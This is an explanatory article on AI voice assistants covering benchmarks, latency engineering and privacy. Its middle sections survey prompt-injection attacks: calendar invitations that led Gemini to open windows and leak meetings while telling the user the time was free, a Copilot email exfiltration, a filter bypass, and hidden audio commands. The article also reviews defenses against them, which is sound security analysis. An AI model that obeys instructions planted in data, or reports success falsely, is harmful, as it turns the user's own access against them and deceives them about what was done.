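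*VoiceAgentBench*, a benchmark from October 2025, contains over 6,000 spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. Some need a single tool call, while others need several, each depending on the result of the one before. The strongest models averaged 60.6 percent on the English requests.

### Accents, noise and names

Ray and colleagues added the difficulties to the shopping tasks one at a time to see which ones reduced task completion the most. The table shows the percentage of tasks each company's model completed.

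| Model's maker | Clean audio | With noise | With accents | With interruptions and asides | With everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 45 | 40 | 44 | 33 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 71 | 67 | 60 | 57 | 45 |
| xAI | 48 | 46 | 30 | 52 | 39 |

With accented speech, xAI's model lost more than a third of its successes, while Google's lost almost none. A single average would hide this difference from buyers, so a user with a strong accent could find an assistant far less reliable than its published score suggests. The researchers call the results indicative because the accents came from synthetic voices. xAI's model did slightly better with interruptions, but this may be due to chance.

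The models also had trouble distinguishing speech addressed to them from other sounds. OpenAI's responded to nearly every cough, "mm-hmm" and remark to somebody else, while Google's failed to respond to almost a third of the customer's turns. An assistant that responds to remarks meant for others could take "not now, sweetie", said to a family member, as an instruction to cancel the booking.

Names and email addresses caused the most trouble, because the agent could not open the customer's account without them. The researchers had told the models to ask for names letter by letter, but the models got names wrong even when the customer spelled them.

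The usual measure of a speech recognizer, word error rate, can hide such mistakes because it gives every word the same weight. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports a test that counts how many exact values a recognizer preserves, such as the email addresses, phone numbers and account numbers that tool calls depend on. People recorded 300 workplace clips containing 1,482 of these values. Two widely used recognizers, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet, both had a word error rate near 10 percent, but Whisper preserved 87.3 percent of the values and Parakeet 78.8 percent. Parakeet therefore lost about two thirds more values than Whisper.

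Synthetic callers also speak more fluently than real ones. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses only requests recorded by people, with hesitations and other disfluencies, for tasks that require chains of tool calls. When someone says "book it for seven, no, half past", a fast model may have its tool call ready before the correction arrives.

### The latest scores

Voice models have improved quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 in spring 2026, the best τ-Voice score reported in *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* was 52.1 percent. That figure comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark itself. By November, four systems had passed 68 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*:

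| Model | τ-Voice tasks completed | Success on short tasks with real people | Seconds to first sound | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1 (High) | 79.9% | 92.3% | 0.61 | 1012 |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | 74.5% | 87.4% | 1.34 | 1027 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% | 0.81 | 1059 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, extended thinking | 68.6% | 89.1% | 1.35 | 966 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 93.2% | 1.18 | 1074 |

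The best of these scores is only about 5 points below GPT-5's 85 percent in text. But the text figure is from early 2026 and text models have improved since, so the gap is probably wider now. Scores from different testers are also hard to compare. For example, Sierra scored one xAI model at 67 percent, while Artificial Analysis scored the same model at 52.1 percent.

The third column comes from live calls. Paid participants asked each model to do things like book a dental check-up for Tuesday at 9:30, or order two pizzas and a side for less than $45 with delivery. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* counts a call as a success if the model made the correct final tool call, and excludes calls in which the participant strayed from the task. These errands are closer to what people ask of a home assistant than disputing a phone bill is. The best models get about 19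 in 20 right.

Whether extended thinking helped Gemini depended on the task. It more than doubled the τ-Voice score, but on the short tasks the version without it did slightly better, and participants preferred that version. A home assistant would therefore gain little from reasoning at length about most requests.

These tests cover models that companies sell to developers and don't include Siri AI or Alexa+. The few figures from products in use come from their makers. Riley (2026), in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google*, reports SpaceXSI's statement that Grok Voice handles about 20,000 customer calls a day for the satellite internet service Starlink and resolves roughly 70 percent without a human. This rate doesn't establish how many customers got what they wanted.

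### How long a listener will wait

A person reading a chatbot's answer can watch the words appear, but a person waiting for a speaker to reply hears nothing and may start to wonder whether it picked up the request. Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa's AI, said in the re:Invent talk that a voice assistant has "a second or two" to understand a request, carry it out and reply. Tran added that customers expect a light to switch on or off almost instantly.

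Speed also affects which assistant people prefer. Artificial Analysis (2026) summarizes blind comparisons from August in which the models participants favored tended to respond quickly and sound natural.

A hand-off can use up the whole allowance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant's own model takes 0.4 seconds to decide on a hand-off, the request and reply spend 0.2 seconds on the network, and the outside model takes 1 second to answer. If the assistant reads that answer aloud unchanged, the user waits 1.6 seconds. If the assistant's own model first checks and rewrites the answer, the wait grows by 0.4 seconds to 2 seconds. Delegation is therefore faster than using the same outside model as a tool, but the assistant loses a chance to catch a wrong answer. The τ-Voice results leave out part of this delay because the simulated tools replied instantly.

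Amazon's engineers first applied the usual methods for speeding up software. Alexa begins loading the user's account details and time zone as soon as it detects its name. It makes independent software calls in parallel. It can also begin choosing a service before the user finishes the sentence, since "let me know when" suggests a reminder. These methods helped but were not enough, because most of the delay came from running the language model.

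One remedy was caching. Much of the prompt, including Alexa's instructions and the list of tools, is the same for every request, so the system can process that part once and reuse the result. Reuse works only up to the first difference between two prompts. The engineers therefore moved the stable parts first and the changing parts last. They also replaced long identifiers, which differ for every customer, with short stand-ins, and restored the originals afterward.

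Models take far longer to write text than to read it, so the team also made Alexa's models write less. Having a model reason in writing before it acts can often improve accuracy, but Tran advised against leaving this on in a live product because of the delay. Newer voice models let developers adjust this trade-off. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, for example, has five levels of reasoning effort and uses the second lowest by default.

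Tran said the most effective change was to run the model fewer times per request. If finding a restaurant, checking for a table and booking it are three functions, the model may have to run before each one. A single function that does all three needs only one decision. But it also gives the assistant fewer natural places to stop and ask the user, so a combined function suits "turn off everything downstairs" better than a purchase. The assistant can handle "Alexa, stop" without running a language model.

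### Starting before the decision is certain

Amazon also uses speculative execution, in which the software acts on a quick guess while a better model is still working. Suppose a small model picks a tool in 0.2 seconds, a large model takes 0.6 seconds, and the tool takes 0.5 seconds to run. Waiting for the large model and then running the tool takes 1.1 seconds. With speculation, the software starts the tool the small model picked at 0.2 seconds and has the result at 0.7, by which time the large model has confirmed or rejected the choice. If the small model is right 80 percent of the time, the average wait is 0.78 seconds.

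When the guess is wrong, the software discards the result and runs the right tool, which still takes only 1.1 seconds in total. Unlike a routing cascade, speculation doesn't slow down hard requests. But both models run every time, which raises the maker's computing costs.

Under Tran's rule, software may make a call early only if the call has no unintended side effects or is easy to undo. Looking up free tables twice does no harm, but booking two tables or messaging the wrong person would. For the restaurant request, the software could search for tables early but would have to wait for the large model before booking one.

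Another remedy is to have a fast model talk while a slower one works. In OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, a voice model conducts the conversation and passes reasoning and tool calls to a second OpenAI model. In scores from Artificial Analysis, the choice of second model made a large difference to how many tasks GPT-Live-1 completed but little difference to how quickly it first responded. With GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, it completed 74.5 percent of the τ-Voice tasks and took 1.34 seconds to make a sound. With the model Sol at low effort, it completed 59.3 percent and took 1.24 seconds. Each configuration had only one trial on τ-Voice.

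A voice assistant can start speaking before it has the answer. "Let me check" fills the silence truthfully, but a talking model that says "that's booked" before the working model has finished falsely reports success. The user can also keep talking in the meantime. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests whether voice agents cope when a user asks about progress, adds a task or withdraws a request while tools are still running. If the user says "actually, don't", the assistant has to pass that to the working model before the booking goes through.

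### A message to the wrong Nora

Suppose a user says, "Text Nora Keane that the scan was clear." The user's contacts include Nora Keane, a close friend, and Nora King, a colleague. The recognizer transcribes the name as "Nora King".

Everything after that goes smoothly. The assistant correctly routes the request to the messaging app, and the model correctly chooses the function for sending a message. It looks up "Nora King", finds exactly one match, and writes this call:

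```json
{
  "name": "send_message",
  "input": {
    "contact_id": "c_0417",
    "text": "The scan was clear."
  }
}
```

The call passes the orchestrator's checks because the function and the contact exist and both arguments have the right format. The app sends the message and reports success, and the assistant says, "I've sent your message to Nora." Nora King has now received private medical news meant for Nora Keane, who is still waiting for it. The assistant's confirmation is true, but it leaves out the surname, so the user has no chance to notice the mistake.

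The error went unnoticed because the wrong name, Nora King, was in the contacts. Otherwise the lookup would have failed and the assistant would have asked who the user meant. A message thread in which Nora Keane had asked about the scan that morning could also have revealed the error, but only to a model that could see the thread.

The assistant could prevent the mistake by reading the details back before it acts: "Text Nora King that the scan was clear?" This works whether or not the software detects a possible error, but it slows down every request, including the correct ones. Suppose the assistant would send 5 of every 100 messages to the wrong person, and a read-back takes four seconds. If users catch four of the five errors, they spend 400 seconds to prevent four mistakes, or 100 seconds each. That delay is worthwhile for medical news but not for "I'm outside". The assistant can shorten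 the read-back by repeating only the part most likely to be wrong ("To Nora King?"). People who hear such questions all day will also start to say yes without listening, so they will catch fewer errors.

Another remedy is to ask again only when there is reason for doubt. The software could compare the name with the other contacts, detect that "King" and "Keane" sound alike, and ask, "Nora King or Nora Keane?" If it asked about 10 of the 100 messages, took five seconds each time, and prevented three errors, users would spend about 17 seconds per prevented error. But the software has to detect when it might be wrong, and two of the five errors would still remain.

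How the assistant asks also affects whether it gets the name right. If an accent or a bad microphone caused the first error, asking the user to repeat the name may produce the same error again. Asking the user to spell it can fail too, as it did for customers in τ-Voice. The assistant is more likely to hear the answer correctly if it offers a choice between two names than if it asks an open question. If the names sound the same, as Reid and Reed do, reading them aloud can't help, and the assistant needs to show them on a screen or use a description such as "Nora from work".

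Artificial Analysis runs a test called τ-Entity, in which a voice agent calls a simulated customer to collect one missing detail, such as a name, an address or a medication. The agent decides when to repeat the value, spell it or read it back. It passes a task only if it gets the value exactly right in all three audio conditions, two of which distort the line or the speech.

The assistant could also act at once and let the user undo the action. This adds no delay to the 95 correct messages, and it works well for a wrong song or the wrong light, because the user notices immediately and the mistake has no lasting effect. The assistant must say what it did, as in "Sent to Nora King" instead of "Sent". The action must also be reversible, and some actions are not fully so. The recipient may already have read a message by the time it is deleted, and a restaurant may charge for a late cancellation.

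An assistant can make some actions reversible by delaying them. It could say "Sending to Nora King" and hold the message for ten seconds, so that the user can say "no, Keane" before it leaves the phone. The user doesn't have to answer if the name is right, but a user who has left the room won't hear the announcement. For the scan result, a short question before sending is safer. Once another company's service has carried out an action, the assistant can undo it only if that company provides a function for doing so. If a booking plugin has book_table but no way to cancel, the user has to phone the restaurant.

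## Instructions hidden in text, results and sound

The message about the scan reached Nora King by accident. An attacker can cause similar mistakes on purpose by leaving an instruction where the assistant will find it during another task. In a prompt injection, a model treats text or sound that should be data as an instruction. For example, a user asks what is on the calendar this week, and the assistant obeys an order addressed to it in one of the entries.

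Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without its authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf. In the original example, from the 1980s, a compiler had permission to write in the directory that held a computer's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. Likewise, a stranger who sends a calendar invitation may get the recipient's assistant to open the recipient's windows, if the assistant can control them.

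### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. If someone puts a command in the time field of a booking form, the booking service treats it as an invalid time. A language model instead receives the maker's instructions, the user's words and the contents of an email as one long sequence. The orchestrator can label each part, but the labels are also text, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training.

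A model also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in an email, because a user may reasonably ask it to "do what my landlord asks in that message." The model has to determine whose instructions to follow, and it can get this wrong.

Apple's *Secure your app*, a June 2026 session, calls the problem of hidden instructions "an active research area" and advises developers to reduce the risk. It distinguishes two kinds of damage. In data poisoning, the attacker changes an argument to a function, so that a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. In action poisoning, the attacker changes which function runs, so that a request to summarize an email makes the model send it to a malicious website.

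The damage depends on what the assistant can reach. Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for a system that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send information out. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* points out that a phone assistant with Siri's new abilities has all three. In March 2025, Willison guessed in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* that this danger had delayed Siri's rebuild. Apple had said only that the work was taking longer than expected.

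A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, showed how the three combine. Researchers at Aim Security found in 2025 that a single email could plant instructions, which Copilot carried out when the recipient later asked about something unrelated. According to Scientific American, the data was sent out through an image that the software loaded automatically, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it.

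Apple broadens the third part of the trifecta to any action with side effects, which suits an assistant that controls a home. Unlocking a door sends no data anywhere, but it could let in a burglar. Mail and calendars are also risky because strangers can write to them. If the same assistant reads the calendar and controls the lock, anyone who can send an invitation may be able to use it to unlock the front door.

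### What an outside party can do under each connection

The outside party may be hostile, or it may be an honest company whose server an attacker has taken over. It may also pass on text that an attacker wrote, such as a restaurant review. In each case, the connection determines what the attacker can do.

When Siri delegates a request, the outside model returns text. That text could give dangerous medical advice or tell a user to call a fake number for their bank, and it seems somewhat more credible because Siri presents it. The text can also affect later actions if Siri keeps it in its context, as in Apple's karaoke example. A model that rereads ChatGPT's list to find the third song also reads everything else in the answer.

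A tool call discloses the least to the outside service, but its result goes to the model that can use all the assistant's tools. A booking service could misreport which tables are free. It could also include an instruction to forward the user's email. If the model followed it, the model would be the confused deputy, using mailbox access that the service never had. Limiting what a service receives therefore doesn't limit the harm its reply can do. Tool descriptions also reach the model, and can contain instructions as well as promotional language that biases its choice of tool.

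In a transfer, the outside agent controls the dialogue. It can take several turns to gain the user's trust before asking for a card number, or pretend to have handed the user back. It has no access to the device's tools, so it can influence them only through what the assistant accepts when the transfer ends. If the assistant's model reads the whole transcript, a hostile agent can place an instruction in any of its turns. It has much less room to do so if the assistant accepts only a fixed form with fields for the time, the party size and a confirmation number.

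Under model replacement, the outside model writes the tool calls, so a hostile one can misuse them without any injection. In the earlier example of the dinner guests, it could write a call that sent their phone numbers to someone else. Only the orchestrator's checks or the user's refusal could stop that call. A replacement model that isn't hostile can still follow an instruction hidden in an email, so its resistance to injection matters as much as the quality of its answers.

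### The calendar invitations that misled Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested these dangers on Google's Gemini web app, its phone app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker needed the victim's email address and delivered the instruction in an ordinary invitation, email or shared document. The instruction took effect after the user asked Gemini about their meetings, mail or files.

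Google had partly guarded against this by preventing Gemini's agents, which handled the calendar, the home and other services, from starting one another. But each agent's output went to a single orchestrating model, which could start any of them. Text from a calendar entry could therefore reach the one component that could use the home agent to control the windows.

The researchers describe 14 scenarios and rate the risk of each:

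| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user through Zoom; opening windows; stealing emails; a worm that spreads to the user's contacts |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details; phishing |
| High | Abusive speech; turning on a boiler; switching lights; locating the user |
| Medium | Spam; deleting calendar events; downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

Two of the 14 are less direct than the rest. The disinformation scenario relies on an earlier researcher's demonstration, and the paper argues that an attacker could extend the email theft into a worm. The paper's headline figure is that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its own list gives 10 of 14, or 71 percent.

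Each rating combines impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of four scores, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. Most of these attacks score 3 for equipment (a laptop is enough), opportunity and preparation time, and 2 for expertise, knowledge and the user's involvement. The average is 2.5, and the researchers count anything from 2.4 upward as "very likely". The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is to attempt, not how often it succeeds.

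The team reported its findings to Google in February 2025. Google responded by asking users to confirm more actions, including those that involve their documents and mail, cross between apps or control a device. It also improved its detection of unsafe links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google tested the changes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. It described its defenses as robust but did not publish success rates. In its statement, Google called the scenarios "theoretical," although the researchers had filmed the attacks on a working product.

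### What researchers found next

After those fixes, SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* reported another calendar flaw in January 2026, which the security company Miggo found and which has since been mitigated. According to Android Authority, when a user asked whether they were free on Saturday, Gemini summarized the user's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event that the attacker could see, and told the user that the time was free.

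Here the data got out through a new calendar event. Creating one is one of the most ordinary things an assistant does, so a list of sensitive actions could easily omit it. Gemini's harmless answer also gave the user no reason to check.

RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports an attack on the small language model that earlier Apple systems made available to apps. Researchers at RSAC, which runs a large security conference, combined an input that looks like gibberish to people with a way of disguising text from Apple's filters. The attack worked on 76 of 100 random prompts. The researchers estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people were using apps open to the attack, but saw no sign that criminals had used it. Apple strengthened its protections in version 26.4 of its systems.

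That result concerns an older model, not Siri AI. According to Scientific American, no independent researchers had tested Siri AI in real use when Apple announced it in June 2026. Apple has described how its safeguards should work, but a measured success rate for attacks would be much better evidence.

### Sounds that a model obeys and a person misses

Microphones pick up sounds other than the user's voice, and some speech models act on sounds that a listener would ignore. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, hid instructions in recordings by altering the audio in ways that sound like natural echo. If a user then asked an assistant to transcribe a meeting or identify a song, the model would follow the hidden instruction instead.

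The attack's average success rates ranged from 79 to 96 percent across 13 models that process sound directly, even with user requests the researchers hadn't used to prepare the audio. Its effects included refusing the user's request and misusing tools. Voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure ran unauthorized searches, downloaded malicious files and emailed out user information. The researchers reported the flaws to both companies.

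To prepare the audio, the attacker needs access to the inner workings of the target model or a closely related one. This is an obstacle when the model is secret, but many companies publish their speech models or similar versions. The attacker must also get the altered recording to the assistant, for example through an online video or by joining a meeting that the assistant is recording.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who has no access to the model but plays a sound near the device while the user is talking. Some of the sounds were too high for people to hear, some resembled background noise, and others were audible speech that a listener might not follow, such as very fast or foreign speech. A voice check on the wake word wouldn't stop this attack, because the real owner has just said it.

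The team tested 11 agents on eight kinds of task, such as controlling a home or managing money. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has since replaced with Gemini 4, followed the injected instructions 69.1 percent of the time on average. The tools were simulated, and the researchers warn that a real product might refuse some of the actions. But selected attacks also worked on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone. Volunteers had trouble noticing or understanding some of the sounds.

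Chen's attack steers models that take in sound directly, so its success rates don't apply to assistants such as Siri AI, which turn speech into text before a language model processes it. However, older attacks fooled speech recognizers with inaudible sound, and an injected command that ends up in the transcript looks just like the user's own words. A transcript also omits the evidence that a second voice was speaking.

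### Filters and warning labels

A filter checks incoming content and blocks what looks like an attack. It requires no change to the assistant's tools and usually doesn't interrupt the user. But attackers can keep changing their wording until something gets through, and RSAC's attacks, which were designed to beat a filter, succeeded 76 percent of the time.

Suppose a filter catches 96 percent of malicious invitations, and each version's chance of getting through is independent. An attacker who sends 25 versions has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one past the filter, and the extra invitations cost almost nothing to send.

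A stricter filter blocks more harmless emails, and an assistant that leaves out a real message from a doctor also fails its user. If one email in 10,000 is malicious and the filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones, it will block about 100 harmless emails for each malicious one that arrives.

To detect instructions hidden in sound, Liu and colleagues built a filter that separates overlapping voices and checks whether they belong to the same speaker. It detected up to 96 percent of attacks without a prior recording of the owner's voice. False alarms increased when several people were talking, so the filter would be least useful in settings such as a family dinner.

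Apple also recommends "spotlighting," in which the developer marks outside content as untrusted before the model reads it. Apple classifies this as a probabilistic measure, because an injection can include text that undermines the marking. Removing sensitive data from the prompt is more reliable, since a model can't leak an account number it never received. However, this also prevents the assistant from using the number for a legitimate payment.

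### Approval before an action

With confirmation, the orchestrator stops before a risky action and asks the user. If the user declines, the action never runs, whatever the model wrote, so this defense doesn't depend on recognizing the attack.

According to Apple's session, Siri AI decides when to ask by combining fixed information about the action with the current state of the system. The fixed information includes whether the action deletes something, sends data out or changes shared content. Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, a forum answer from the same month, adds that the same risk evaluation determines when the user must unlock the device. Developers can make the unlocking rule for a standard action stricter, but not looser.

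Apple's timer example shows why a fixed list of risky actions isn't enough. Even a seemingly harmless timer can carry an injected instruction, because the model can write one into the timer's label. The instruction can then enter a new conversation when the user later asks which timers are running. Siri AI may therefore ask before setting a timer in one situation and not in another.

The main objection, as with read-backs, is that people approve by habit. Someone who approves 30 genuine actions a day approves nearly 11,000 a year, and an attacker needs them to approve only one false request. Google's account of its tests omits how many users decline a false request, so nobody can tell how much protection its confirmations add. Asking less often should keep people more alert, which is a good reason for Apple's risk-based approach, but skipping a question is safe only if Apple has estimated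 the risk correctly.

If the misled model writes the confirmation question, it can describe the action falsely, much as Gemini gave a harmless answer while it copied the user's meetings. The orchestrator should write the question itself from the actual arguments, such as "Send your meetings for Tuesday to this address?" On a speaker, an unfamiliar email address is hard to judge by ear, so a screen would help.

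AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) reported that Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, wants Siri AI to offer more independent tools only when Apple can be sure that users understand the risks. Six days later, *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast* (Chawake, 2026) reported that Ternus was pressing engineers to move faster and that an agentic Siri could arrive in 2027. Users' understanding of the risks is a weak safeguard. Nassi and colleagues argue that most users aren't security experts and that the product has to protect them anyway. They recommend a countdown with a cancel button as a last resort, but leave it out of their estimate of the remaining risk because it depends on the user stopping the attack.

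### Fewer tools after reading outside content

Another defense is to restrict what the assistant can do once it has read something a stranger could have written. After Gemini opens a calendar entry, for example, the orchestrator could block the home controls and any saving to long-term memory, so that even a completely misled model couldn't open a window. The restriction has to last as long as the outside text stays in the conversation, because several of the harmful actions in the Gemini study came a turn after Gemini had read the entry.

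Nassi and colleagues estimated the effect of such limits together with filters, isolation between agents, confirmations for chains of actions, and a comparison test. The test works out what the assistant would do with and without the outside content, and checks with the user when the actions differ. This roughly doubles the computation, and it also interrupts users who want the assistant to act on an email.

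With all of these in place, the researchers lower the average likelihood score from 2.5 to 1.17, which makes an attack "unlikely", and none of the 14 risks rates above medium. They based the new scores on their own judgment of how hard an attack would become, not on new attacks. The 1.17 average is also just below the cutoff of 1.2. If attackers needed slightly less expertise than the researchers assume, one extra point would raise the average to 1.33, and the most damaging scenarios would go back to high.

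A strict limit would make voice assistants less useful. In Apple's June demonstration, Siri looked up a World Cup schedule online, searched the user's messages for a mention of coconut cookies, drafted an invitation to a watch party and prepared to send it to a group chat. Because the website and the messages both contain other people's words, a strict limit would leave the user to send the invitation by hand. A softer rule could let Siri continue after the user confirms, but this brings back the problem of users confirming out of habit.

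### Planning without reading untrusted text

Separation designs try to keep more of the assistant's abilities by dividing the work between two models. One plans and never sees outside content, while the other reads that content and has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on the design, the request "Text Ana the address Dan sent me" might go through these steps:

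1. The planning model reads only the user's sentence. It writes a short program that finds Dan's message, extracts the address, looks up Ana's number and sends the text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and gives Dan's message to the reading model.
3. The reading model returns an address. The interpreter stores it with a tag showing that it came from Dan's message, and another showing who may read it.
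4. Before the text goes out, a policy checks the action, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

If Dan's message contains an order to send the user's photos to a stranger, it may mislead the reading model, but that model can't call a tool, and the planning model never sees the order. The tags are meant to stop a subtler attack, in which the right function runs with the wrong data. The policy can refuse to send anything to a number that came from an untrusted message instead of the user's contacts. But the reading model can still return a false address, which would send Ana to the wrong restaurant.

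*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents that use tools, while completing tasks about as well as before. The filters' results were much weaker. However, AgentDojo doesn't test spoken requests, and CaMeL's extra model runs would take up some of the second or two a voice assistant has to reply.

The design works less well for requests such as "Do what my landlord asks in that email," because the steps are in the email, which the planning model is not allowed to read. Someone must also write the policies, and a policy that refuses every phone number found in a message would stop a user from texting a plumber whose number a neighbor had sent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python, some features of which make it hard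 to prove in advance where data will go.

CaMeL assumes that the planning model can be trusted. Under model replacement, that model belongs to another company, and keeping strangers' emails away from it doesn't protect the user if the model itself is hostile. The checks on each call would still help, as long as the assistant's maker runs the interpreter and writes the policies. If a hostile planner issued a call to send the user's contacts to an unknown address, the interpreter could block it.

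## What data leave the assistant and what counts as consent

An assistant can disclose private information without any attacker, because every hand-off sends some of the user's data to another company. Suppose a user photographs a letter from a landlord and says, "Ask ChatGPT whether this rent increase is legal." Three kinds of data may leave the phone:

- the request, meaning the user's own words
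- the attachment, which is the photo of the letter
- the context that the assistant adds by itself, such as the user's country or an earlier message from the landlord

The user has just spoken the request, so they know what it contains. They also chose the attachment, though they may not have thought about the two names and the home address at the top of the letter. They usually can't see the added context.

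Some of that context is a few fixed fields, such as the country and the language. An assistant that can search the user's messages and calendar may also add what it finds there. *PrivScope* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways such an assistant can send too much. When it asks a cloud model to find a dentist, it might include free times left over from scheduling a client meeting. It might also add the user's date of birth, which the search doesn't need, or give the exact home address when the neighborhood would do.

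Software can withhold such context. SiriKit, Apple's older framework for connecting apps to Siri, gives an app only the relevant part of a request, according to Apple's *SiriKit security for iOS, iPadOS, and watchOS*. If someone asks Siri to pay their mother through a payment app, Siri shares her identity with the app only if the user has given it permission to see their contacts. Otherwise, the app receives only the words "my mother".

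### What ChatGPT receives through Siri

According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, the extension sends OpenAI the request and any attachments, along with the time zone, country, device type, language, and the feature the person is using. Apple hides the device's IP address but passes on the general location it implies, which OpenAI can use for purposes such as preventing fraud.

The version of these terms in force in May 2026 dates from December 12, 2025, six months before Apple announced Siri AI, so Apple may have revised them since. They already list more data than the 2024 version, which IronCore Labs' *Privacy Guide to Apple Intelligence with ChatGPT* quotes. According to that earlier version, only the request, its attachments and a general location went to ChatGPT. It did not mention the time zone or device type. Either Apple began to send more data, or it began to describe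 the same data more fully.

What OpenAI may do with the data depends on whether the user has connected a ChatGPT account:

| | Without a ChatGPT account | With a ChatGPT account |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | OpenAI must not store requests or answers unless the law requires it | OpenAI may log requests, attachments and session history, and can save conversations in the account |
| Training | OpenAI must not train its models on the data | OpenAI may train on the data, depending on the account's settings |
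| Identity | OpenAI receives nothing tied to the user's Apple Account | The request belongs to a ChatGPT account, usually with a name and email address |

When someone uses ChatGPT without an account, the protections depend on OpenAI keeping to the terms, because its servers must receive the text of a request to answer it. Hiding the IP address does little when the text itself identifies the user. IronCore Labs, a security company, gives the example of a letter that includes the sender's return address.

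Signing in gives users access to OpenAI's latest models, which is a reason to give up the stricter terms. According to OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations*, a signed-in user can still turn off training in the account's settings. But if someone starts a conversation through Siri without an account and continues it in the ChatGPT app or on the website, the conversation comes under OpenAI's ordinary privacy policy. They could easily do this without noticing that the terms had changed.

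A request to ChatGPT can leave records at Apple as well as OpenAI. Apple records how many requests a user sends to ChatGPT and roughly how large they are. If the user has agreed to help improve Siri, Apple may also log the audio and transcript, though it says it doesn't tie them to the user's Apple Account.

### What Private Cloud Compute promises

Apple makes much stronger promises about requests that go to its own models on servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, names five requirements for the system:

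- **Stateless computation:** a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterward.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** the system's technical design has to enforce the protections, so that they don't rest on company policy.
- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's staff have no special way into a running server, even to repair it.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't single out one person's data without attacking the system broadly.
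- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

The last requirement works through attestation, a server's cryptographic proof of the software it is running. The phone checks this proof before it sends anything and encrypts the request so that only servers with approved software can read it. Apple publishes the compiled software, and researchers can inspect it for code that stores or forwards data. Apple also offers them research tools and, through its bounty program, access to live servers in a research mode.

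Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code, but that Apple's openness helps others test its claims. Most users therefore rely on researchers to do the testing and report what they find.

Until 2026, all of this ran on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centers. Apple then extended the system to Google Cloud for the hardest requests, using Nvidia graphics chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple neither makes nor houses these machines, which created new risks. Someone could tamper with a machine before it entered service, or a chip could give false proof of what software it was running.

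Apple responded by keeping a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak data, it also requires proof that relies on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest or compromised vendor shouldn't be able to deceive a phone. Apple's own servers continue to run in parallel, according to InfoQ (2026).

The Google part of the system has had less outside scrutiny. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer and publish an updated security guide and details of the research program later in the year. The Next Web's *Apple rebuilt Siri on Google’s AI and Nvidia’s chips* (2026) reported that month that nobody had published an independent audit. It also reported that Google's contract bars it from training on the data, though the companies could renegotiate that ban.

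### Why the promises stop at an outside company

Private Cloud Compute protects data from the people who run its servers, but it can't control what another company does with a request after receiving it. OpenAI's servers don't have to prove to the phone which software they run, and Apple has no technical way to make them delete anything. For the rent question, the terms in the table replace the five guarantees.

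The cryptographer Matthew Green makes a broader version of this argument in *The future of Siri* (2026). He thinks the system is probably good enough to keep Apple and Google from reading what it processes. But a useful assistant also has to search, make bookings and send messages, and each of these actions can release private information outside the system.

Green's example is a business dinner for six. The assistant reads the user's messages to learn when the guests are free and that one of them, Mike, is allergic to Szechuan peppercorn. The same messages reveal that Mike is having an affair. To find a restaurant, the assistant could send several cautious searches. It could also give a more capable outside model thirty facts about the guests and ask for a place that suits everyone, which would be quicker and might well work better. Private inference works as Apple promised in both cases,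 but how much the outside company learns depends on how the assistant writes its queries.

The search service's operator has a commercial reason to prefer the longer query, since it could help target advertising. Green adds that a government could press a company to make its assistant report suspicious behavior. Encryption can't prevent either use of the data, because the assistant's maker would have programmed it to send the data.

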